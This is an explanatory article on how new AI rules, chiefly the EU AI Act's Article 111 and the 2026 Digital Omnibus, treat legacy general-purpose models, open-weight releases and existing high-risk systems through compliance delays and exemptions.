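# Grandfathering existing and open-weight AI models under new AI rules

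## What it means to grandfather an AI model

Grandfathering means exempting something that already exists from a new rule, or giving it more time to comply, while the rule applies in full to whatever comes later. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, cites the entry in Black's Law Dictionary, an exemption for "something that existed before the law's effective date", and explains the idea with a factory. Five years ago the factory installed a smoke scrubber that met the rules of the day. A cleaner and cheaper scrubber is now on the market. Anyone who builds a factory now should install the new one. But if the old factory has to switch, it pays for a whole scrubber and the public gains only the difference in smoke between the two, so it may be better to leave the old factory alone.

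AI laws run into the same problem, because developers had released thousands of models before any such law applied to them. A rule's cut-off date separates old models from new ones, and a legacy model is one that its developer released or put on sale before that date. Legislators can give legacy models a compliance delay, which ends on a fixed date, or an exemption until changed, which lasts until somebody significantly alters the model. They can also write a prospective-only rule, which covers only acts, such as releases, that happen after it takes effect, or they can make no allowance at all. Some developers publish their models as files, and nobody can get the copies back, which is a complication that scrubbers don't have.

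### Models, weights and the people who handle them

An AI model turns inputs into outputs using a very large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. The developer sets the weights by training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts them using a large amount of data. Fine-tuning adjusts the finished weights through more training, usually on far less data, to suit a narrower purpose such as answering medical questions. The result is a derivative model, a term that also covers models made by merging several sets of weights or by training a small model on a large one's answers.

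An AI system is a model plus whatever makes it usable. The European Commission counts the interface as a component of the system, so a chatbot is a system and the network underneath it is a model. One model can be used in thousands of systems. The EU's 2024 AI Act sets separate duties for models and systems. Under the Act, a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks is a "general-purpose AI model".

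Most people use AI models over the internet, while the models stay on computers the developer owns or rents. The developer can filter requests and answers, swap the model for a newer one or switch it off, and every user gets the change at once. With an open-weight model, the developer posts the weights for download, and anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify a copy without asking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that such a release is irreversible and that users can remove the safeguards more easily than they can with a closed model. Researchers have tried to build resistance to misuse into the weights themselves, but the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo that work.

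More than half of the commercially available foundation models (large models that others build on) were open-weight in 2025, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed models by only several months.

Four kinds of people turn up in the rules, and one company can be all of them at once:

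- The developer trains the model.
- The provider, under Article 3 of the AI Act, develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, for money or free.
- The deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes.
- The host stores weights for others to download, or runs the model for customers on its own machines.

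The AI Act's definitions include no host. The nearest role is "distributor", and that definition mentions only AI systems, not models.

### Retroactive rules, prospective rules and late enforcement

*Transition Policy* (Kaplow, 2003) distinguishes three ways to apply a new rule. A government may apply it from now on to investments people made earlier, extend it back into the past, or confine it to later activity. Lawyers call only the second retroactive. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the US Supreme Court refused to let a victim of workplace harassment claim damages under a statute that Congress passed after the harassment. The Court held that a rule is retroactive if it "attaches new legal consequences to events completed before its enactment", and that upsetting someone's expectations is not enough. US courts presume that a statute is not retroactive unless Congress has clearly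 chosen to make it so, and the European Union's *Joint Practical Guide*, a handbook for people who draft EU law, permits retroactive regulations only in exceptional cases.

A law that fines a developer for having released an untested model last year is retroactive. Requiring a safety report for every model a developer still offers is prospective, even for models built under older rules, because the duty applies to what the developer continues to do. The developer may still experience the requirement as retroactive. Kaplow gives the example of an investment that pays off evenly over thirty years. If the government changes a tax after the first year and applies the change only to later years, the change is nominally prospective but still affects twenty-nine thirtieths of the return.

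Open weights make this distinction harder to draw. A company that serves a model does something new every day, but one that posted the weights once and then took down the page has arguably finished. A duty attached to the upload then looks like a duty on a completed transaction, which the Court in *Landgraf* counted as one form of retroactivity.

A prospective-only rule avoids the difficulty and needs no exemption clause, because it never applies to old releases. US air-pollution law treats lawnmowers this way. The standards apply only to newly made engines, as Huber (2011) explains in *Transition Policy in Environmental Law*, so owners can keep a mower as long as it runs, however much cleaner newer mowers get.

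Late enforcement is something else, and it isn't grandfathering, at least on paper. The duty binds old and new alike from the start, and the regulator simply has no power yet to punish anyone. (In practice relief can creep in anyway: Huber notes that a regulator who enforces selectively can spare existing businesses under a rule that formally makes no distinction.)

To tell whether a law delays duties or only punishment, one has to distinguish three dates: entry into force, when the text becomes law; the date of application, when its duties start to bind; and the start of enforcement, when an authority may begin to use its powers. The drafters' handbook gives two reasons for a gap between entry into force and application: governments need time to set up the bodies the law creates, and the people it binds need time to prepare.

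For general-purpose models under the AI Act, the three dates fell about a year apart. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, the duties on providers of these models applied from 2 August 2025, and enforcement started on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Enforcement started later than the duties because Article 113 applies the chapter on general-purpose models from the 2025 date, except for Article 101, which covers fines. During the year in between, the Commission's AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers of the most advanced models. Since August 2026 it can also demand information and access to a model, require providers to reduce risks, and fine them up to 3% of global annual turnover, according to the Commission's notice on its enforcement powers.

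Journalists mix these dates up too. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*, a news report on the August 2025 date, uses the wrong term in its headline, since the Act had already been in force for a year. Someone who took August 2026 for the start of the duties would think that the provider of a general-purpose model released in September 2025 had most of a year before they applied, but the provider owed them from the day of release.

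### The four choices in a transition clause

Any clause that treats old models differently has to determine, intentionally or not, the cut-off date, the event that must happen before that date, what is exempt from the rule, and what ends the exemption.

The cut-off date is often the date of application, but it doesn't have to be. Drafters can set it later to be generous, or earlier, even on the day a bill becomes public, so that nobody gains by rushing a product out. An early date may reach conduct from before enactment. The Court in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* recognized stopping people from getting around a statute just before it passes as a legitimate purpose of a retroactive provision.

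Whether a model is grandfathered also depends on which event the clause compares with the cut-off date. Training, release, sale and first use can be months apart. Suppose a company finishes training a model in May, releases it in the United States in July and in Europe in September, and a bank starts using it in December. With an August cut-off, the model is old if the clause uses training or the first release anywhere, but new if it uses the European release or the bank's first use. For general-purpose models, the AI Act uses "placing on the market", which Article 3 defines as the first making available on the Union market, so this company's model would be new in Europe. Supply free of charge also counts if it occurs in the course of a commercial activity, which matters for open-weight models because developers often give them away.

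A grandfather clause can exempt a model, a system, a single unit or a company. If it exempts only the model, a chatbot built on that model after the cut-off is a new system and is not exempt. Exempting single units makes sense for tractors, because each machine leaves the factory on its own date. EU lawmakers rejected that approach for high-risk AI systems, which face the AI Act's heaviest requirements, in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the July 2026 amendment also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under its explanatory recitals, if a provider lawfully put one unit on the market in time, later units of the same type and model share the grace period as long as the design stays the same. Exempting a company is the broadest option, since it could cover models the company has not built yet. US land law has a similar exemption. When Congress made the Sabinoso region of New Mexico a wilderness area,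 it let established grazing continue there, which by Huber's account benefited twelve permit holders.

An exemption may end on a set date, when the owner changes what is exempt, when an official decides, or never. A set date is the least open to dispute. US law gave owners of existing underground storage tanks until 22 December 1998 to upgrade or close them, with fines of up to $11,000 a day for tanks that stayed in operation without the upgrade. By a later official estimate, over a quarter of tanks were still out of compliance. When a change ends the exemption, the owner has some control over the timing and a reason to avoid the change indefinitely or dispute what counts as one. Coal-fired power plants in the United States were exempt from strict emission limits until their owners modified them, and Huber describes decades of litigation over the word "modification" while the plants kept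 running. An official decision can be delayed. Existing hazardous-waste sites had lenient interim terms until the Environmental Protection Agency ruled on their permits, and the backlog of applications extended those terms for years.

### One model, released a day early

Suppose a company called Larkfield releases a model, Heron, on 31 May 2027. It serves Heron from its own computers and also posts the weights. A new law applies from 1 June 2027, which is also the cut-off date, and requires developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and publish a safety report. In March 2028 Larkfield significantly changes the design of the version of Heron on its own servers. Assume that the change neither makes Heron a new model nor counts as a new release, though real cases are seldom this clear. Larkfield's duties under the law depend entirely on the transition clause.

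| Clause | On 1 June 2027 | After the change in March 2028 | On 1 June 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance delay of two years | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Test and report |
| Exemption until changed | Nothing | Test and report | Test and report |
| Prospective-only rule | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| No exemption | Test and report | Test and report | Test and report |

Under the compliance delay, Larkfield's duties begin on a set date, whether or not it changes Heron. Under the exemption until changed, they begin when Larkfield changes Heron, and if it had left the model alone it would never have had any duties. The prospective-only rule covers releases on or after 1 June 2027, so it never applies to Heron's original release. If Larkfield later publishes the altered weights as a new release, the law covers only that release. With no exemption, Larkfield has a single day between launch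 and full duties. That is harsh but not retroactive, as long as the law applies to Larkfield because it continues to offer Heron and doesn't penalise the launch itself.

If Larkfield had waited until 1 June to release Heron, the test and report requirements would have applied from the first day under every one of these clauses. Releasing it one day earlier gives Larkfield two years under the compliance delay, nine months under the exemption until changed (longer if it leaves the design unchanged), and a permanent exemption under the prospective-only rule. It makes no difference where there is no exemption. Legislators can combine these approaches in a single statute. Article 111 of the AI Act, for example, contains both compliance delays and an exemption until changed, for different kinds of model and system.

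The posted weights complicate even this simple case. Larkfield can test Heron and publish a report whenever the law requires it, because neither task requires changing anyone's copy. If the law also required a new safeguard inside the model, Larkfield could add it to the version on its servers and to future downloads, but the copies from 31 May would stay as they were. The exemption until changed is also hard to apply here, because after March 2028 there are two Herons, an altered one on Larkfield's servers and an unaltered one on other people's machines. Unless the clause specifies which of them has lost the exemption, a court will have to decide.

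## The EU's two-year delay for existing general-purpose models

Article 111(3) of the EU AI Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to meet the Act's requirements for general-purpose AI models they put on the EU market before 2 August 2025. The requirements took effect for newer models on 2 August 2025, so a company that launched a model in the EU that day had to comply immediately, two years sooner than if it had launched the day before.

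The delay applies to each model separately, so a developer with an old model and a new one must comply for the new one during the delay. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) extend the delay to an old model's entire lifecycle, including later updates by the same provider. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

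The Commission has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026, but it can't yet use it for legacy models because the duties for those models haven't taken effect. Providers of newer models had a year of duties before they could be fined, whereas for legacy models the duties and the possibility of fines begin on the same day. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million.

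The Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems but did not move these dates. It changed Article 111 in two places, replacing paragraph 2, on high-risk systems, and adding a paragraph 4, on AI-generated content. It left unchanged the point in Article 113 that applies the chapter on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's note written after the Omnibus, still gives 2 August 2027 as the general deadline for older models.

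The new paragraph 4 does affect products built on legacy models. Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text and were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output as artificial in a machine-readable way. The company behind an older chatbot therefore already has to mark the chatbot's output, while the provider of the underlying model has until August to meet the duties for that model.

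### The duties that fall due in 2027

The deadline applies only to legacy models that count as general-purpose. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify, however large it is. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times as much. Systemic risk is a risk specific to the most capable models that could seriously affect the EU market, for instance by harming public health or security. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

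| Duty from 2 August 2027 | Ordinary legacy model | Open-source, no systemic risk | Systemic risk, open-source or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
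| Risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The technical documentation, which authorities see only on request, describes how the provider trained and tested the model and gives the evaluation results. The copyright policy has to cover how the provider identifies and respects rights holders' refusals to let others mine their work for data. Since one policy can cover all of a provider's models, a company that already complies for a 2026 model has little to add for a 2024 one. But each model needs its own training-data summary, and the provider may have to reconstruct what data went into a model several years after training it.

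The provider of a systemic-risk model must also notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, and keep assessing and reducing its risks throughout its lifecycle. The Commission doesn't accept planned or existing mitigations as an argument that a model poses no systemic risk, although they count towards the duty to mitigate that risk.

Open-source providers are exempt from the documentation duties because publishing a model already makes much of it transparent. They must still meet the two duties on copyright and training data because publishing the weights reveals little about either.

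Many open-weight models won't qualify for this lighter treatment. The licence has to let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider has to publish the architecture and usage information along with the weights. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement once a product has more than a certain number of users. Narrow, proportionate safety restrictions are acceptable. The provider also can't charge for the model, though it may sell optional support or a premium version. A company that publishes its weights under a research-only licence therefore has the same paperwork due in August 2027 as one that has never published any weights.

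### How a model gets its market date

Whether a model is a legacy model depends on when somebody first made it available on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission lists examples of what counts:

- uploading the model to a public hub or repository for direct download
- offering it through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model
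- offering it through a cloud service, or copying it onto a customer's own machines
- building it into a chatbot or mobile app that people in the EU can use
- using it internally for work that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU

The first such event sets the model's market date. If a developer opened an API to European customers in July 2025 and posted the weights in October, that date is in July. When a developer uploads a model to a hub, the developer, not the hub, is the provider.

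The last example on the list could let a company claim the delay for what everyone else would regard as a new model. Suppose a company began using an unreleased model in June 2025 to screen job applicants in the EU, and launched it publicly that winter. On the Commission's reading, the model was probably on the market from June, so it could qualify for the delay. The company would have to show that the internal use affected people's rights and that the internal and public versions were the same model.

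A release outside the EU doesn't by itself set the date that counts for the delay. If an American developer released a model in the United States in June 2025 and Europeans first used it in November, whether the developer gets the delay depends on how the model reached those users.

The developer blocked European customers from its API until November, so the model's market date is in November. That makes it a new model, and the duties applied from the first day.

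**The developer posted the weights on a public hub in June, without restrictions.** The model was most likely placed on the market that month, which would make it a legacy model even if nobody in Europe downloaded it before November.

The developer supplied the model to an American app maker, which launched its app in the EU in November. The model reached the EU market with the app, so it counts as new. The developer is the model's provider and must meet the obligations, even though it did nothing in Europe itself.

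**The developer did the same, but its licence ruled out the EU.** The model again counts as new, but now the app maker is the provider. The exclusion must be "clear and unequivocal" and must cover building the model into systems meant for the EU.

The hub case is the least certain. The Commission's example is an upload for direct download "on the Union market", and the guidelines leave open whether it is enough that Europeans can open the page. But if a developer has to exclude the EU expressly to avoid responsibility when someone else brings a model in, a worldwide release with no exclusion presumably includes the EU. The Commission also insists on assessing each case individually, in line with its general guide to EU product rules.

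The guidelines also don't cover a developer that excluded the EU in June 2025 and dropped the exclusion a year later. Under the Act's definition, the model would first be supplied in the EU in 2026 and would count as new. So a developer that kept a model out of the EU before the cut-off, perhaps out of caution about the Act, would have less time to comply than one that released the same model everywhere. This is a strange result for a safety law, but it follows from using the EU market date, which avoids the need to track launches elsewhere.

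### Retraining, unlearning and missing records

Some duties concern what a developer did years ago. It may have collected text in 2022 from websites whose owners had refused permission, or failed to keep proper records of its sources. It could fix the first problem by retraining the model without that text, which can mean paying for the whole training run again, or by unlearning, which alters a finished model to remove the influence of particular data.

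The Commission deals with this in paragraph 111 of the guidelines. Providers of legacy models don't have to retrain them or make them unlearn anything in three situations:

- it isn't possible to do this for actions performed in the past
- some of the information about the training data isn't available
- retrieving that information would place a disproportionate burden on the provider

The provider must clearly disclose and justify every such instance, both in its copyright policy and in its summary of the training data.

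The relief is conditional, not a general permission to leave old models as they are. A provider that relies on it has to disclose the gap, partly in the public training-data summary. A developer that can't reconstruct its 2022 dataset, for example, would have to explain in that summary what is missing and why it couldn't recover it. Copyright holders are likely to read that explanation closely, and the guidelines don't protect anyone from a copyright lawsuit because they concern only the AI Act.

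The Commission's wording is imprecise, though. The second and third situations are about missing information, which is a better reason for an incomplete summary than for not retraining. The Commission probably meant to cover both, but it doesn't quite say so. It also doesn't define "disproportionate burden", so a wealthy developer and a small one could make the same claim and get different answers. The paragraph covers only retraining and unlearning, so the provider of a legacy model with systemic risk must still assess and mitigate that risk from August 2027.

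Newer models get no equivalent relief. The Commission asked developers that were already training a model on 2 August 2025, and expected trouble complying, to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply. It promised "particular consideration" to companies that had never put a systemic-risk model on the market before, but the duties still applied.

### Guidance and enforcement since August 2026

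The Commission has said it will review the guidelines as soon as experience requires it. As of December 2026, its publication page still lists only the version of 18 July 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 2026, but it describes the same compute threshold and August 2027 deadline, so the 2026 date looks like a mistake rather than a sign of a new edition.

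The AI Office has added an FAQ. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, it covers topics including modified models and open-source releases, and confirms that the office prefers technical talks with companies but will use its formal powers when talks aren't enough. In its general answers on the Act's timing, the European Commission still gives 2 August 2027 as the date the Act starts applying to older general-purpose models.

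The AI Office took its first formal step three weeks after the powers began. On 24 August 2026, it sent its first requests for information, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia and asked about safety, security and how they train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

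On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that "the AI Act is fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases. The Act isn't yet fully enforced for legacy models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, adds that the Commission wouldn't say which versions of the companies' models are available in the EU. Outsiders need that information to work out whether a model is a legacy model. The Commission doesn't appear to have said anything specific about legacy models since its powers began, beyond repeating the 2027 date.

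### Hosted models that retire before the deadline

The two-year delay postpones the duties only if the model is still available when the delay ends. Developers that serve models from their own computers publish retirement dates, and nearly all the dates for models released before August 2025 fall before August 2027.

By 15 June 2026, Anthropic had retired every Claude model launched before the cut-off, according to its *Model deprecations*. OpenAI will shut down API access to o3 on 11 December 2026 and to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. It had already removed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from the ChatGPT app in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

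Google's schedule is less settled. Google's *Model versions* gives 17 June 2025 as the release date of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 16 October 2026 as the earliest possible retirement date for both. The third-party tracking page *Gemini 2.5 Pro* gives 1 December 2026 as that model's shutdown date. In September 2026, the same site's page *Gemini 2.5 Flash* listed no announced shutdown date for the cheaper model on Google's developer API.

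| Model | Release or version date | End of API access | Time left until 2 August 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 19 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13½ months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 8 months |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | Almost 8 months |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 6½ months |
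| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 6½ months |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | None announced by September 2026 | Unknown |

Published shutdown dates can slip. The Google developer forum post *Gemini 2.0 flash discontinuation date* notes that the shutdown of the Gemini 2.0 models moved from 31 March to 1 June 2026. But a two-month delay wouldn't keep any model with a shutdown date in the table available past the deadline.

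For most of these models, then, the delay amounts to a permanent exemption, at least on the developer's own service. OpenAI will have offered GPT-4o for more than seventeen months after the cut-off without having to produce the Act's model documentation or training-data summary for it, though it may have done some of this work voluntarily. The delay also lasts longer than some models stay in service. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 exactly a year after the date in its version name.

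Nothing suggests that developers timed the retirements to avoid the Act. Anthropic says it retires models to free up capacity for new ones, and that the cost of keeping old models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. The drafters chose a period that turned out to be longer than most hosted models stay available.

A model can remain available after its developer retires it from its own API. Amazon's Bedrock service and one of Google's cloud platforms set their own schedules for retiring Claude models. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Anthropic has kept Claude Opus 3 accessible after its official retirement and hopes to make other past models available again. If any of these models is still offered in the EU in August 2027, its provider will have trouble arguing that the deadline doesn't apply.

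It is less clear what a provider must do about a model that is no longer available or in use. Read literally, Article 111(3) covers any model placed on the market before the cut-off, even if nobody still offers it. The provider would then have to publish a training-data summary in 2027 for a model nobody can use. The Commission describes a model's lifecycle as its development, market availability and use, which suggests that the duties end when all three have ended, but the guidelines don't address retired models directly. The AI Office seems unlikely to spend much effort on them.

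Open-weight models have no shutdown date, because downloaded copies remain in use even if the developer deletes the download page, and many developers will leave the page up. The August 2027 deadline will therefore matter most for models whose weights were public before August 2025. From that deadline, the provider of an open-source model without systemic risk needs only a copyright policy and a training-data summary. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must meet all the obligations for general-purpose models, including mitigating risks from a model that is already on other people's machines.

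## The EU's exemption for existing high-risk systems until they change

Article 111(2) of the AI Act exempts existing high-risk systems from the high-risk requirements until their design changes significantly. A company that never makes such a change never has to comply, unless the system is meant for public authorities. This is more lenient than the rule for legacy general-purpose models, whose providers have to comply with the Act by August 2027 whether or not they have changed the model.

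An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or insurance pricing. It can also be part of a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a toy, a lift or a medical device, if a fault could endanger people and the product needs an outside safety assessment. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, build in logging and human oversight, and complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements.

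The exemption covers systems placed on the market or put into service before the high-risk rules apply. The Digital Omnibus set those dates at 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The exemption benefits all "operators", including deployers as well as providers, so an employer using an exempt hiring tool has no duty under these rules to tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to assess them. Old systems must still comply with the Act's prohibitions, including the bans on AI-generated intimate and child abuse imagery that took effect on 2 December 2026.

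Read literally, the clause exempts even more, because under Article 111(2) of the EU AI Act, "this Regulation", meaning the whole Act, applies to these operators only after a significant change. Since August 2026, a chatbot that interviews job candidates has had to disclose that it is a machine, but on the literal reading that duty would end in December 2027. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended this. Recital 39 of the amending regulation, which explains the clause, refers to the provisions "applicable to high-risk AI systems", so a court would probably limit the exemption to those provisions.

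### Public authorities and the EU's own databases

Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. A significant change before then ends the exemption. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but not this deadline. This shortened the time between the start of the rules and the deadline from 48 months to 32 for Annex III systems, and from 36 to 24 for Annex I systems.

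It is unclear whether the 2030 deadline applies to a hiring tool that both banks and town halls buy. The word "intended" suggests that the provider's stated purpose decides, so a vendor that advertises its tool to every kind of employer probably has to make it comply by then. Nothing in the clause forbids the vendor from keeping an older, exempt version for its private customers, but maintaining two versions may cost more than it saves.

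Article 111(1) sets a separate compliance deadline for AI components of the EU's large-scale IT systems, which include the Schengen Information System and the Visa Information System. Components on the market or in service before 2 August 2027 must comply by 31 December 2030. In the meantime, anyone who evaluates one of these IT systems under its founding law must take the AI Act's requirements into account.

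Because the Omnibus didn't change Article 111(1), a high-risk component that goes into service in October 2027 misses that paragraph's cutoff but meets the one in Article 111(2). Public authorities use these databases, so the component's deadline would be 2 August 2030, which is, oddly, five months earlier than the deadline for older components.

### One sale before the cut-off date

Under EU product law, each unit must normally meet the rules in force when it leaves the factory, even if the manufacturer has made the same product for ten years. Recital 39 of the European Union's amending regulation makes an exception for high-risk AI. If one unit was lawfully on the market or in service before the cut-off date, the provider can go on selling units of the same type and model, without new duties or a new certificate, until the design changes.

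Suppose a company sells one copy of Shortlist, a tool that ranks job applicants, to a bakery chain on 15 November 2027 and a thousand copies to other private employers in 2028. Recruitment falls under Annex III, so the cut-off date is 2 December 2027. Under recital 39, all 1,001 copies are exempt because the first was sold before that date. A competitor that launches a nearly identical tool on 2 December 2027 has to complete a conformity assessment before its first sale.

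The recital also sets no limit on how long the sales can continue. The company could still be selling Shortlist in 2035, and an applicant whom it ranks poorly that year would have no protection from the high-risk rules. (Data protection and discrimination law would still apply.)

In March 2029, the company redesigns how Shortlist ranks people, so it now has to comply fully, including the conformity assessment. If Shortlist runs on the company's own servers, every customer gets the new design at once. If customers install it themselves, some will decline the update and keep the old version. Their copies haven't changed, so they presumably remain exempt. It is less clear whether the company may keep selling the old version alongside the new one, because the recital ties the full duties to a change in "that AI system" and doesn't mention parallel versions.

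*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, explains that a recital isn't binding on its own, but authorities and courts use it to interpret the articles. Article 111(2) refers to "systems" that have been placed on the market, which could mean either a design or a single copy. The recital favours the design, and that is likely to be enough to settle the meaning.

### What counts as a unit of software

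The idea of a unit comes from physical goods. An online service has accounts rather than copies to count, and all its customers may be using the same program on the same server. But one unit is enough for the exemption, so it rarely matters whether a unit is an account, a licence or an installation. The important questions are when the first supply took place and whether later customers are still getting the same system.

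A system, like a model, reaches the market when somebody first supplies it in the Union. The European Union (2024) defined the alternative, "putting into service", as supplying a system for first use directly to a deployer, or for the provider's own use, in the Union and for its intended purpose. One customer with a working login in November 2027, or an employer starting to use a tool it built for itself, should therefore be enough. A free trial could also count. A sales demonstration probably wouldn't, since nobody has received the system. A pilot under the Act's rules for real-world testing wouldn't count either, because Article 3 expressly excludes it.

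Showing that the system is still the same "type and model" could be harder. A web service may change every week and, unlike a lift controller, may have no type number or certificate. A provider that claims the exemption in 2030 will need archived code, saved weights and a log of changes to show what its system looked like before the cut-off. The exemption frees the provider from the Act's documentation duties, but keeping much of the documentation would still be wise.

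If Shortlist's customers only choose different settings, they are all using one type of system. The answer is less clear if the company trains a separate ranking model on each customer's past hiring decisions, because each customer in 2028 then gets a model that didn't exist in November 2027. The company would say that the training method is the design and each model is a product of it. A regulator could reply that the model does the ranking, and that two models that rank people differently aren't the same system. The recital's wording, which suits toys and lifts, leaves room for both views.

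### How the postponement enlarges the exempt group

The original Article 111(2) set a single cut-off date of 2 August 2026 for all high-risk systems. The Omnibus tied the cut-off to the date the high-risk rules apply, and also moved that date. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old cut-off.

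| | Annex III (sensitive uses) | Annex I (regulated products) |
|---|---|---|
| Original start of the rules | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| New start of the rules | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Postponement of the rules | 16 months | 12 months |
| Original cut-off for the exemption | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| New cut-off for the exemption | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Extension of the exemption | 16 months | 24 months |

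For regulated products, the cutoff date for the exemption moved back twice as far as the date when the high-risk rules start to apply. An AI-based medical device that first went on sale in September 2026 would have missed the exemption under the original text, and its manufacturer would have had to meet the high-risk rules from August 2027, at least for the devices it sold from then on. Under the new text, the device is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption now covers every high-risk system launched in the extra 16 or 24 months, plus all the units that providers sell later under recital 39.

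The new cut-off is unclear because the clause refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", but Article 113 gives several dates for different parts of that chapter. Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, a law firm's note on the proposal, mentions only 2 December 2027. Using that date alone would exclude products launched between December 2027 and August 2028 from the exemption. The better reading is that each category of system has its own date, because recital 39 refers to systems already on the market before "the relevant provisions" apply.

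The Omnibus moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The treatment of existing machines will depend largely on how the Commission drafts those requirements.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year when the Act takes full effect, which is right only for new systems. Existing public-sector systems have until 2030 to comply, and existing private ones have no deadline unless they change.

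### What counts as a significant design change

The Act doesn't define "significant changes in their designs", but Recital 177 of the 2024 Act treats the phrase as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines. A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. A high-risk system that is changed in this way must undergo a new conformity assessment.

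The Act's definition of "substantial modification" is hard to apply to a legacy system, because such a system never had an initial conformity assessment under the Act. There is no list of planned changes to compare a new change with, and no compliance for it to affect. The only workable approach is to ask whether the change would have called for a new assessment if the system had been subject to the requirements all along.

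For a hiring tool such as Shortlist, some answers are fairly clear:

- **A security patch or a new layout** shouldn't end the exemption. Recital 39 protects a design that "remains unchanged", which taken literally would rule out even small alterations, but the article requires a significant change and the article prevails.
- **A new purpose**, such as choosing which employees to dismiss, probably would. Article 111(2) mentions only the design, but recital 177 adds the intended purpose.
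- **A different underlying model** usually would. Recital 128 gives a change of software architecture as an example of something that may affect compliance. A new model brings different training data, errors and security weaknesses, even if the screen looks the same to the recruiter.

Retraining is harder to classify. If the company retrains the same model on last year's applications and the rankings barely move, it can argue that the design is the same and only its parameters have changed. But if the retrained model rejects noticeably more women, the change is the kind that the rules on data and accuracy are meant to address. The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale, but only for changes that the provider specified in advance and covered in the conformity assessment. A legacy provider can't strictly meet that condition. A written retraining schedule from before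 the cut-off date might persuade a regulator, but the regulator doesn't have to accept it.

How the law treats model replacement matters because many AI products run on another company's model. OpenAI is retiring GPT-4.1 from its API less than two years after release, and products that depend on it have to switch. If Shortlist used a hosted model with a similar lifespan, the company would have to replace it by about 2029 and would probably lose the exemption through no choice of its own. The supplier might also update the model without the company's knowledge. Article 111(2) doesn't specify who has to make the change, so such an update could also end the exemption.

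Nobody can withdraw the weights from a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines, so the company can keep the same model for as long as it likes. The exemption therefore favours products built on downloaded weights. It also gives companies a reason to leave those products unchanged, even when a newer model would be more accurate or less biased.

A customer can also make the change that ends the exemption. Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The Omnibus requires the original provider to help by supplying technical documentation, describing known limitations and giving access for testing. But if the original provider was exempt, it may never have written the documentation, and it could argue that it is exempt from the duty to help too. A customer who plans to modify a legacy system should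 settle in the contract what help the original provider will give.

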